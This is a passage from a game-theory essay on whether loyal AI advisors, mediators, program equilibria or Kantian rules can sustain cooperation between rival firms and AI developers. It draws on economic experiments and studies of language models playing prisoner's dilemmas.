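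A state that has fallen behind in AI may still be able to retaliate in ways other than racing, such as imposing sanctions or sabotaging data centres. If such measures lowered P from 72 to 40, the threshold with T at 200 would fall from 0.78 to 0.63. They would not have this effect if the lead protected the leader from them, so the leader's military and economic vulnerability matters as much as technical progress.

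The argument that repeated dealings favor restraint looks stronger in most ordinary uses of AI. A firm that hands its pricing or purchasing to AI agents gains a little each quarter, and its competitors can usually see the results and can buy similar agents. The worry that honest advice will recommend defection is much more serious in a race to superintelligence, where one unobserved push might bring a lead that no later response could undo.

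## The case that better reasoning destroys cooperation that limited reasoning sustained

If everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction leads selfish players to defect from the start. Over 100 rounds, the two firms would each earn 7,200 by defecting and 10,000 by always showing restraint. Real players usually do better than the theory predicts, as Alchian and Williams did at RAND. If the firms show restraint only because they don't carry the induction back to the first round, an advisor that does so for them could cost each firm up to 2,800.

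Game theorists have offered several explanations for why players cooperate even when they know when the game will end. A player may be unsure whether the rival is selfish, may have too little memory to plan a late defection, or may not bother with small gains. A perfect advisor would threaten cooperation in each case, but it would need to know more in some cases than in others.

### A small doubt about the rival

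Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that firm B believes firm A is probably selfish and rational, but sees a small chance, say 5%, that A can only play tit for tat.

If enough rounds remain, B should try restraint even if there is only a 5% chance that A plays tit-for-tat. Mutual restraint with a tit-for-tat player gives B 28 more per round than mutual defection. If A is selfish, B can stop restraining as soon as A defects, and so ends up with only 8 less in total than under constant mutual defection.

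If A is selfish, it can profit from this by pretending to be a tit-for-tat player. Its first unprovoked defection would give it away, and both firms would then defect in every remaining round. While the end is far off, A earns more by keeping up the pretence for 100 a round than by defecting for a single round at 112.

Kreps and colleagues prove that a selfish A is certain to play tit for tat as long as more than a fixed number of rounds remain. With the two firms' payoffs, that number is 4/*q* + 2, where *q* is the probability B assigns to A being a tit for tat player. It is 82 rounds if *q* is 5% and 22 if *q* is 20%, however long the game lasts. In a game of 1,000 rounds where *q* is 5%, the equilibria that serve both firms best have no defection in the first 900 rounds.

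The paper calls these bounds loose, and a larger doubt can sustain restraint almost to the end. If B sees at least a one-third chance that A plays tit for tat, there is an equilibrium in which both firms restrain until two rounds are left. A selfish A then defects in the second-to-last round, and B defects in the last. The RAND game ended this way too, although its payoffs were different. In this equilibrium, B is most tempted to defect early when three rounds remain. At a probability of exactly one-third, it expects 100 + 76 + 85.3 from following the plan and 112 + 64 + 85.3 from defecting at once and restraining in the next round. Both total 261.3.

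A perfect advisor would tell B that A is selfish, but if it does so privately, the firms' behavior may not change. Suppose B knows the truth but A isn't sure that B knows. A still plays tit for tat, hoping to fool B, and B acts as if it were fooled because it gains too. Kreps and colleagues extend the argument to a case in which A knows that B knows, but B is unsure of that. Restraint until near the end stays rational as long as A's selfishness is not common knowledge. A public announcement would end the restraint, even if both firms had already heard the same information from their own advisors.

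Restraint is more fragile if the doubt is about payoffs. Suppose each firm thinks there is a small chance that the other would get only 95 by defecting alone, and so would prefer mutual restraint. The firms can then restrain until the last few rounds, but they may also fail to cooperate for long. Both firms need to have this doubt, because if everyone knows that one of them would get 112 by defecting alone, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round.

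### A memory too small to count the rounds

In Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), the players are selfish and know everything about each other, but the complexity of their strategies is limited. Neyman treats a strategy as a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the player's choice, and the rival's choice then determines the next state. The grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperation and one for permanent defection.

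A firm that wants to restrain for 99 rounds and defect in the hundredth has to count the rounds, which takes 100 states. With 99 states, it can plan a first defection no later than round 99. Against the grim trigger, it would gain 12 in round 99 and lose 28 in round 100. Constant restraint is therefore an exact equilibrium if both firms have between 2 and 99 states. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so a short memory makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

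This simple version would fail if an advisor could count to 100. But Neyman's theorem also covers players with far more states than rounds. His survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that the number of states can be as large as any fixed power of the number of rounds, and players can still get as close as they like to full-cooperation payoffs if the game is long enough. With the third power, a game of 10,000 rounds would allow a trillion states, though the theorem doesn't establish whether 10,000 rounds are enough.

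Cooperation disappears for certain only when memory grows exponentially with the length of the game. In a game of 100 rounds, about 10<sup>30</sup> states would be enough to carry out any strategy, and constant defection would again be the only outcome. The survey also shows that cooperation can survive in long games if just one of the two players has a limited memory. A could hire an advisor with unlimited memory and still cooperate with B, but if B hired one as well, limited memory would no longer sustain their cooperation.

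### Ignoring small gains

*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) drops the assumption that firms insist on their best response and lets them settle for one that is nearly as profitable.

Suppose both firms follow the grim trigger for 100 rounds. A can gain only by defecting in the last round, which raises its total from 10,000 to 10,012. If neither firm cares about a gain of roughly a tenth of one percent, both can cooperate to the end. Radner finds that when firms choose quantities, a cartel can last for any given time if the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms and the industry's life is short, every such near-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

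A loyal advisor would not ignore the gain of 12, even though it would hardly change its principal's total. B's advisor would expect the defection, and the unravelling would begin. Even without advisors, firms might stop ignoring the gain. It is tiny compared with 10,000 when they make their plans, but in round 100 it is the difference between 100 and 112.

### How restraint changes with experience

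Experiments support the reputation model to some extent. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) controlled whether people could build a reputation and manipulated their beliefs that an opponent was irrational or altruistic, and subjects responded much as the model predicts. More recently, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their opponents to do and found the answers generally accurate. People who expect some restraint from a stranger are therefore often right, so an honest advisor would have no mistake to correct.

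If restraint depends on shallow reasoning, it should fade as players learn how the game works. Earlier studies disagreed on whether it does. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses the raw data from five of them, covering 340 people in 15 sessions, and reports a new experiment. People in these studies played a game of fixed length several times, with different partners.

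Average restraint rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight. These averages combine two opposite trends, so the rise in longer games does not rule out unravelling. Beginners switch back and forth between restraint and defection. With practice they settle on restraint until a chosen round, as long as their partner does the same, and defect from then on. This removes many early defections, which raises the average, but the round in which they plan to defect also moves earlier, which lowers it. Embrey and colleagues found this shift towards earlier defection in every version of the game once the erratic play had disappeared.

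Cooperation can take a very long time to break down, however. They fitted a learning model to each person's choices and used it to simulate much longer experience. Where the payoffs favoured restraint at the start, a good deal of cooperation could survive, though it kept declining. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found a similar pattern in simulations in which successful strategies spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for a long time before defectors eventually wiped it out. A good advisor could lead a player to defect without going through this slow decline.

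Embrey and colleagues also question whether shallow reasoning explains why people show more restraint in longer games. A longer game makes it harder to reason back from the end, but it also makes restraint worth more. Suppose one of the two firms is choosing between the grim trigger and constant defection, and thinks its rival is too. In a game of two rounds, it should try the grim trigger only if it thinks the rival is at least 33% likely to do so. In a game of four rounds, 10% is enough, and in a game of ten, about 3%. When the new experiment changed the number of rounds but kept the value of cooperation constant, first-round restraint hardly changed. Many people may therefore show restraint because it is a good bet, and a clever advisor might recommend it for the same reason.

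Weaker reasoners do not simply cooperate more, either. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots. Cognitive ability predicted how many errors they made, while a lasting bias towards cooperation was associated with non-cognitive differences.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare models that answer immediately with *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps first. Li and Shirado gave models a prisoner's dilemma in which each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200 (*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, 2025). Each model made the choice 100 times.

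| Developer | Without explicit reasoning | Chose restraint | With reasoning | Chose restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | o1 | 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | The same model with extended thinking | 96% |

The reasoning version showed less restraint in every pair, but the difference varied widely. Only the Claude pair compares a single model with reasoning on and off, and its restraint barely changed. The other pairs compare different models, which may differ in more than reasoning.

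A second test also kept the model the same and varied how much it reasoned. GPT-4o played a game in which four players could each contribute to a shared fund. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning. In one run with five steps, the model's list ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. Extra reasoning can therefore greatly reduce cooperation, at least in that model.

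Li and Shirado also had groups of four GPT-4o and o1 models play ten rounds of the shared-fund game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from its contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. The two confused firms faced the same problem when they considered hiring advisors.

These models were not quite comparable to loyal advisors, though. Nobody told them to maximize one player's earnings, and the instructions described future interaction as "uncertain", so restraint was not clearly a mistake.

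De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, obtained a different result in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. They compared three older models without explicit reasoning with three newer reasoning models, all playing against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating while they exploited it. The partners also differed in their reputations and facial expressions.

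Average restraint did not fall from the older generation to the newer. GPT-4o showed restraint 43% of the time and GPT-5.2 54%, while Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both showed it about 57% of the time. The newer models treated partners very differently, showing restraint in 91% of rounds with generous ones and 18% with extortionate ones. The older models showed restraint in 74% of rounds with generous partners.

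De Melo and colleagues also tested a "harmony game", in which restraint is the dominant choice. The older models chose restraint only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they expected the partner to defect and wanted to match it. The newer models chose it every time. Better reasoning increased restraint in this game because restraint was the best response.

Most of these results would make sense if better reasoning brings models closer to the best response. That usually means defecting in a single round, showing restraint with a partner who reciprocates, and always showing restraint in a harmony game. But de Melo and colleagues stress that their two generations of models also differ in size, training data and safety training, so reasoning may not have caused the change.

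Among the newer models, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round (round 20), Claude Sonnet 4.6 always showed restraint, and Gemini 3 always showed restraint if the partner had a good reputation. GPT-5.2 did what a loyal advisor would recommend. It didn't lose earlier cooperation by doing so, because the scripted partners could not anticipate the defection and defect first. These experiments did not test whether two such models would defect earlier and earlier to pre-empt each other.

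### Good advice about an imperfect rival

An advisor that can reason back from the last round need not assume that the rival does the same. The rival may reciprocate, may have learned only to defect near the end, or may ignore small gains. The advisor's job is to recommend the best response to that rival for the player it advises.

Suppose the firms will play ten rounds, and B restrains through round 9 as long as A does but always defects in round 10. A would earn 760 by defecting in every round. Its best plan is to restrain for eight rounds and defect in the last two, which would earn it 984. If it waited until round 10 to defect, it would earn 12 less. A loyal advisor would therefore recommend restraint for most of the game, and B would earn 936 if A followed that advice.

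This reply works well if only A has such an advisor, or if B has one too but A cannot be sure that B follows it. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, even a selfish player with a perfect advisor plays tit for tat to appear cooperative to its rival. Better advice would then make cooperation smoother by preventing the erratic switching seen in beginners.

### When both sides are known to follow good advice

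Once B learns what A's advisor has recommended, B's best response is to defect in round 8, which raises its payoff from 936 to 956. A's advisor expects this and recommends defecting in round 7. After ten such adjustments, counting A's original move from round 10 to round 9, no cooperation is left and each firm earns 720. People in the laboratory take many games to make even some of these adjustments, but two advisors that can predict each other could make them all before the first round.

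The reply fails completely only if it is common knowledge what the payoffs are, which round is last, and that both firms will follow advice that maximizes their own payoffs. A little doubt about any of these may be enough to save cooperation. Neyman showed in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* that even a very small departure from common knowledge about the number of rounds can be enough. Developers who cannot tell when an AI race will be decided have much more doubt than that.

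Rivals also cannot be sure that people will follow the advice they get. B cannot rule out that A's managers will reciprocate out of habit or a sense of fairness, whatever their advisor recommends. If firms let AI agents make the choices, and everyone knows which model each firm uses, much of that doubt could disappear. De Melo and colleagues warn that someone who knows which model is behind an agent could use that knowledge to time a defection. A rival that expected an agent to defect in round 20, as GPT-5.2 did, would have reason to defect in round 19.

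A firm might therefore do better with an agent that is known to be imperfectly loyal. In a game of 20 rounds with the two firms' payoffs, two agents known to follow perfect advice would earn 1,440 each. Suppose A instead appoints an agent that retaliates against any defection but otherwise restrains through the last round, and B knows this. B's best response is to restrain for 19 rounds and defect in the last. A then gets 64 in round 20 but earns 1,964 in all.

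By Schelling's logic, A's loyal advisor should recommend appointing that agent before the game begins. In round 20 the same advisor would recommend replacing the agent, so that A gets 72 instead of 64. If B expects A to be able to replace it, the unravelling starts again.

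## The case for advisors that act as mediators between players

A *mediator* is a trusted third party that deals with all the players, whereas a loyal advisor serves only one. It recommends choices to the players or makes choices for those who authorize it. In a game of chicken, a mediator that only gives recommendations can do better for both sides than chance or a public coin toss. In a prisoner's dilemma, recommendations achieve nothing, but a mediator that can act for the players can sustain mutual restraint, and loyal advisors will tell the players they serve to authorize it.

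### Private recommendations in a game of chicken

In the AI race that formed a game of chicken, the risk of catastrophe is 5% if one developer builds and 20% if both do. Each developer gets 0 if both restrain, 5 if it builds alone, −14 if only the other builds, and −18 if both build.

If the developers cannot coordinate, they may end up in an equilibrium where each restrains with probability 4/9. Each then expects a payoff of about −7.8 whether it builds or restrains, and both build 31% of the time. A public coin toss would prevent both from building if only A builds on heads and only B builds on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin as long as the other obeys it, and each averages −4.5.

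A mediator can improve on the coin by keeping part of the result secret. For example, it could fill an urn with 14 tickets in front of both developers. Four tickets are marked "both restrain", five "only A builds", and five "only B builds". The mediator then draws one ticket and privately tells each developer only whether it should build or restrain.

If the mediator tells A to build, A can infer that B's instruction is to restrain, and it prefers 5 to 0. If the mediator tells A to restrain, the ticket is one of nine. B restrains on four of them and builds on the other five, so A's expected payoffs are:

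- from restraining, 4/9 × 0 + 5/9 × (−14) = −7.8
- from building, 4/9 × 5 + 5/9 × (−18) = −7.8

A gains nothing by disobeying, and the same is true of B. Each averages −3.2.

| | Both restrain | One builds | Both build | Average payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each randomizes alone** | 19.8% | 49.4% | 30.9% | −7.8 | 8.6% |
| **Public coin** | 0% | 100% | 0% | −4.5 | 5.0% |
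| **Private recommendations** | 28.6% | 71.4% | 0% | −3.2 | 3.6% |

A *correlated equilibrium* is a scheme of private recommendations, drawn from a known lottery, in which no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, states the condition as a set of inequalities. Let *p*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that the lottery recommends *j* to A and *k* to B, and let *h*(*j*, *k*) be A's payoff when they obey. Then for every recommendation *j* and every alternative *q*,

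Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*h*(*j*, *k*) − *h*(*q*, *k*)] *p*(*j*, *k*) ≥ 0,

and B's payoffs must satisfy the matching condition. The sum runs over everything the mediator might have told B, so it takes account of what A learns from its own recommendation.

This condition limits how much restraint the mediator can recommend. With a fifth ticket for mutual restraint in the urn, a developer told to restrain would expect −7 from obeying and −6.5 from building, so it would build. The average of −3.2 is the highest equal payoff that recommendations can give the two developers, well short of the 0 each would get if both were certain to restrain.

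### Why recommendations fail in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a mediator advises the two firms by lottery, recommending restraint to both with probability *a*, to A alone with probability *b*, and to B alone with probability *c*.

When the mediator tells A to restrain, defecting instead would gain A 12 if B restrains and 8 if B defects. A therefore obeys only if 12*a* + 8*b* is at most zero. Probabilities cannot be negative, so *a* and *b* must both be zero. The same argument for B shows that *a* and *c* must be zero. The only lottery left is the one in which the mediator always tells both firms to defect. The proof works for any prisoner's dilemma, because T − R and P − S are always positive.

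In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 6 and the other gets 0. If a fair coin chose one player to defect and the other to cooperate, each would get 3 on average, which is better than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But the scheme fails because the player chosen to cooperate can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too.

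Aumann's main theorem extends the result beyond lotteries that somebody designs. Suppose the players start with the same beliefs, then learn different things from advisors, spies or the news. If it is common knowledge that each makes the best choice it can given what it has learned, the resulting pattern of choices is a correlated equilibrium. Well-chosen information can therefore help players in chicken, but the only correlated equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so no arrangement of truthful reports can lead players who follow loyal advice to cooperate.

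In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked 100 students to design recommendation schemes for robot players that obeyed only if it was in their interest. The students had five attempts at each game and got feedback after each attempt. In two versions of chicken, 93% and 96% ended up with a scheme that the robots would follow, though only 18% and 30% ever found the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% discovered that they had to recommend mutual defection every time. By the fifth attempt, the average design still recommended it only about half the time.

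*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) mentions a variant in which players can bind themselves to obey a recommendation before they hear it. This doesn't help the firms. If B binds itself to a scheme that always recommends restraint, A gets 100 by joining and 112 by staying out and defecting. To make A join, the mediator needs a way to respond when A refuses.

### A mediator that can pay

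One possible response, which Tennenholtz describes in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, is a mediator that can influence players only through credible promises to pay them. It cannot punish them or forbid any action.

In a stag hunt, this can be enough. Suppose T is 95 and the mediator promises 9 to any firm that restrains while its rival defects. If the rival restrains, a firm now earns 100 by restraining and 95 by defecting. If the rival defects, it earns 73 by restraining and 72 by defecting. Restraint is now the dominant choice, so both firms restrain and the mediator never pays.

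Tennenholtz reports that a mediator can bring about an outcome in this way without paying anything exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual restraint is not a Nash equilibrium when T is 112, so the mediator would have to pay each firm a little over 12 for restraining, about 24 in all, every time. That is less than the 56 the two firms gain between them, but someone would have to fund it.

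### A mediator that can act

A mediator that cannot pay players can still sustain cooperation if they let it choose for them. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies such mediators, which act for players who authorize them but cannot force anyone to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both authorize it, but defect for a player who authorizes it alone.

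Each firm now has three options:

| | B authorizes | B restrains by itself | B defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A authorizes** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 112, B gets 64 | A gets 72, B gets 72 |
| **A restrains by itself** | A gets 64, B gets 112 | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 64, B gets 112 |
| **A defects by itself** | A gets 72, B gets 72 | A gets 112, B gets 64 | A gets 72, B gets 72 |

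If B authorizes the mediator, A gets 100 by doing the same and at most 72 otherwise. If B does anything else, A gets the same by authorizing as by defecting. Authorizing is therefore never worse than any alternative and sometimes much better, so A's loyal advisor can recommend it without knowing anything about B. B's advisor recommends it too, and both firms get 100.

The advisors still serve only their own principals and report best responses, but the mediator has added an option that was not in the original game. This option works like the threat of retaliation in a repeated game, except that the retaliation comes in the same round, so it works even if the firms are impatient or know when the contest will end.

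Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by being the only one to authorize. It isn't stable against joint changes, though, since both firms would gain by authorizing together. Mutual authorization is a *strong equilibrium*, meaning that no group of players can change its choices in a way that benefits every member. Tennenholtz also reports a result for larger games in which all players have the same position. If the number of players is divisible by 1 × 2 × … × *k*, a mediator can sustain the best total payoff against any group of up to *k* players. He remarks that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, so a mediator could protect such a game there against groups of up to five. (Members of a parliament cannot actually hand over their votes.)

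### Programs that read each other

A shared computer could take the mediator's place. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that chooses for it. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose both firms submit this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, restrain; otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both firms restrain and get 100. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 72.

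Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain in a single round the outcomes that the folk theorem guarantees for repeated games, including the lopsided one in which A defects a quarter of the time and B never does. A's loyal advisor would like both firms to submit programs that produce this outcome, and B's would like the roles reversed. If the two firms' program texts differ, both firms get 72.

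Two firms that agree on mutual restraint can still fail in this way if a stray comma makes the texts differ. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for reasons like this. They study programs that run the rival's program to see what it does, so two programs that act alike get the same treatment. They suggest that program games can describe interactions between AI agents and between institutions that are transparent to one another.

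Programs that run each other could go on doing so forever. One remedy is for each program to restrain with a small probability, say 1%, without running the rival's program, and otherwise to run it and copy its choice. Eventually one of the nested simulations restrains without running another, and the others copy it in turn. Against a rival that always defects, the 1% chance of restraining lowers a firm's payoff by only 0.08 on average.

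Contracts raise a similar problem. If A promises to do whatever B does, and B promises to do the opposite of what A does, no pair of choices keeps both promises. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, construct a set of conditional commitments that avoids this circularity. In two-player games, voluntary use of these commitments can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Like the mediator, they work because each player cooperates only if the other has signed up. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* points out that some earlier solutions rule out cooperation with a different device that would have made the same choice, because they make each commitment depend on exactly which device the other player uses.

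### Do people follow the recommendations?

Experiments have mostly tested the weakest kind of mediator, which can only recommend. Duffy and Feltovich had 192 people play chicken against changing opponents, for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. Mutual restraint paid 7 each and mutual defection nothing. If only one player defected, the defector got 9 and the other got 3. The players knew the lottery and knew that they were free to ignore it. Different groups received recommendations from different lotteries:

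| Lottery | Correlated equilibrium? | Average payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Matches expected by chance | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third mutual restraint, one-third each one-sided outcome | Yes | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Half each one-sided outcome | Yes | 6.00 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| 40% each one-sided outcome, 20% mutual defection | Yes | 4.80 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
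| 80% mutual restraint, 10% each one-sided outcome | No | 6.80 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

The last lottery would have been best for everyone if they had all obeyed, but a player who heard "restrain" could expect 8.0 from defecting and 6.6 from obeying. People followed its recommendations about as often as chance would predict, and only 51% of the time in the last five rounds. So people mostly followed advice when it was in their interest and they could expect to earn more than they would have without it, rather than simply doing as they were told.

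Even the good lotteries did little to raise earnings. People averaged 5.39 without recommendations, and Duffy and Feltovich found no significant difference in earnings among the four lotteries. A mediator that works in theory may achieve much less when players ignore a quarter of its recommendations. Ignoring the first lottery was generally a mistake, because obeying was still the better choice when some others disobeyed. At the rate others obeyed in the experiment, a player told to "restrain" could expect about 5.0 from obeying and 4.5 from defecting.

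Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, tested a lottery that recommended a move to each player. Mutual restraint paid each player 39 and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector got 48 and the other player 9. The lottery recommended mutual restraint a quarter of the time and never recommended mutual defection. If the other player obeyed, a player told to restrain could expect 21 from either choice and so gained nothing by obeying. According to Duffy and Feltovich, people followed about 80% of the recommendations. If the other player obeys only 80% of the time, a player told to restrain can expect 22.2 from restraining and 22.8 from defecting, so some disobedience was reasonable.

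People did follow the scheme when they played against robots that always obeyed. They did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern for the other player's income does not explain the difference. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* attributes the earlier reluctance to players' uncertainty about what their opponents expected and would do. AI agents that verifiably follow recommendations might remove much of this uncertainty.

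The urn for the AI race also leaves no margin for disobedience. If there is a 20% chance that the other developer disobeys, a developer that hears "restrain" does slightly better by building. A mediator who expected some disobedience could use ten tickets, two for mutual restraint and four for each one-sided outcome. Obeying would then be the best response even to a rival that disobeyed 20% of the time, though each developer would average −3.6 instead of −3.2 if both obeyed.

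### What a loyal advisor would want to know

The urn works only if neither developer knows what the mediator told the other. If A's advisor were loyal and learned B's recommendation, it would tell A. On the four tickets that tell both to restrain, A could then build and get 5 instead of 0. This would raise A's average from −3.2 to −1.8 and lower B's from −3.2 to −7.2.

If both advisors learn the ticket, the four tickets become useless, because each developer would build if it knew that the other was about to restrain. The mediator's best option that treats both equally would then be the public coin, at −4.5. Each developer wants its own advisor to know the ticket, but both are better off if neither advisor can know it. The developers can be told this truthfully in advance and agree to the secrecy.

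So the mediator need not deceive anyone. The contents of the urn are public, and a developer that hears "restrain" correctly believes there is a 4/9 chance that the other heard the same. But the mediator cannot also be a loyal advisor to either side. If one AI system advised both developers, it would know the whole ticket and would have to withhold something from each developer that the developer would want to know. Developers who want the benefits of the urn need a mediator that is separate from their advisors and well protected from them.

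Secrecy is less important in some other games. A public coin does as well as any private lottery if T + S is at least 2R, because the players then get at least as much on average from taking turns defecting as from mutual restraint. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of chicken in which a public and a private device both reach the best payoff possible. The mediator that acts for the two firms needs no secrecy, since its rule is public and each firm can work out what the mediator will do.

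### Trusting the mediator and checking the players

A mediator that chooses for both firms could betray one of them. Suppose A thinks the mediator is honest with probability *h*, and that otherwise it will choose restraint for A and defection for B. If B authorizes the mediator, A expects 100*h* + 64(1 − *h*) from authorizing it too and 72 from defecting on its own. A should then authorize it if *h* is at least 8/36, or about 22%.

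The required confidence is low because A loses only 8 more from being betrayed than from mutual defection. In general, *h* must be at least (P − S)/(R − S). The version of the AI race with a 5% risk of catastrophe in every case is a prisoner's dilemma. In it, a developer gets −4.5 if both build and −14 if it is betrayed, so each would need to be 68% sure of the mediator. If a rival's superintelligence would mean conquest, S would be far lower and almost no mediator would be trustworthy enough. Rival states may also find it hard to agree on a mediator, particularly if a company in one of the two countries built it.

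Any doubt about the mediator also makes A's choice depend on B again. If B stays out and defects, authorizing the mediator is slightly risky for A, because a dishonest mediator might choose restraint on A's behalf. Deciding whether to authorize is then a stag hunt, though usually an easy one. If A is 90% sure the mediator is honest, it should authorize as long as it sees at least about a 3% chance that B will too.

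In some games the players can do without a mediator. *Correlation Without Mediation* (Ben-Porath, 1998) shows that players who talk before the game can approximate a correlated equilibrium as closely as they like if three conditions hold. Each player must have two different Nash equilibrium payoffs, the correlated equilibrium must give each player more than their worst Nash payoff, and the lottery's probabilities must be ratios of whole numbers. The urn meets all three conditions, with each developer getting 5 in one Nash equilibrium and −14 in another. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first, and correlation would gain the players nothing there anyway.

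Players may cheat even if the mediator is honest. The rule for the two firms seems to require little information, because the mediator only has to know who has authorized it. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, treats the information a mediator has as one of the main ways mediators differ, and that information matters once a firm can authorize the mediator only in part. Firm A might give the mediator control of its official operations and secretly let AI agents run another division. B would then show restraint while A defected, and A would get 112.

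Suppose the mediator has a probability *d* of discovering A's cheating in time to defect for B. A's expected payoff from cheating is then 112(1 − *d*) + 72*d*, which is less than 100 only if *d* is above 30%. In the 5% AI race, *d* would have to be above 53%. These detection rates are modest for an ordinary audit, but a hidden AI project may be much harder to find than a second set of accounts.

The same difficulty applies to programs. In Tennenholtz's model, a common computer runs both players' programs, so neither player can show one program and run another. Two companies would need an equivalent of that computer and a way to know that each program's output determined what its company did. Reading a program is less useful if its owner can overrule it, or if it is a large AI model whose behaviour nobody can predict from its files.

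Inspection can also expose secrets that a firm has good reason to protect. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* considers devices that reveal their owners' private information only under agreed conditions, such as when the other side's device will do the same. This might let rivals exchange the information they need to cooperate without either disclosing first.

### When restraint harms outsiders

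A mediator can benefit the players without benefiting anyone else. In the market behind the two-firm example, the firms sell 20 units if both show restraint and 24 if both defect. Customers' gain, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, is 200 in the first case and 288 in the second. Moving the firms from defection to restraint therefore earns the firms 56 more in total but costs their customers 88. Any wider benefit of keeping people in charge of the firms would have to be worth more than 32 to outweigh the net loss.

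Sellers have long used conditional commitments in much this way. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites promises to match any competitor's lower price. These promises discourage price cuts, even though they sound like a service to customers, because a seller gains little from a cut that every rival must match at once. In the models that the paper cites, such promises make the monopoly price the dominant choice for every seller. If competing firms hired one AI system to set their prices, it could keep prices high in the same way without any visible promise, and competition authorities would have good reason to object.

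In the AI race, outsiders gain from the mediator. They face the catastrophe but have no share in the prize, so they care most about the risk, which falls from 8.6% when the developers randomize alone to 3.6% with the urn. Of all the lotteries the developers would obey, the one that is equally good for both and best for them is also the safest for everyone else. But one developer still builds 71% of the time under that lottery, and outsiders might reasonably prefer a law that stopped both.

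## The case for Kantian optimization as the advisor's rule

A mediator adds an option to the game. The economist John Roemer proposes leaving the game as it is and changing how players choose. Each player asks which action it would want everyone to take, rather than which action is the best response to the others. Roemer calls this *Kantian optimization*, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. An advisor could use the same rule to choose its recommendations.

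If all players are in the same position, the action that each would most like everyone to take is a *simple Kantian equilibrium*. For the two firms this is restraint, since each prefers 100 to 72. In the AI race that was a game of chicken, both developers would hold back and get 0, whereas the best private recommendations gave them −3.2.

In *Kantian Allocations*, Roemer (2006) found that the rule implies cooperation only if the rewards to cooperation are large enough. Suppose T rises from 112 to 200 and the two firms can randomize. If each restrains with probability *p*, they average 72 + 120*p* − 92*p*², which peaks at about 111 when *p* is 65%. In general, the rule recommends full restraint only if 2R is at least T + S.

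### Two boats in one fishery

Suppose two boats share a fishing ground, and each earns its effort times (30 minus their total effort), because crowding lowers the catch per hour.

As with the two profit-minded managers who chose quantities earlier, each skipper's best response to an effort of *b* by the other is (30 − *b*)/2. If both play it, each puts in 10 and earns 100. A Kantian skipper instead chooses the effort *x* that they would want both to choose, which means maximizing *x*(30 − 2*x*). If both do this, each puts in 7.5 and earns 112.5.

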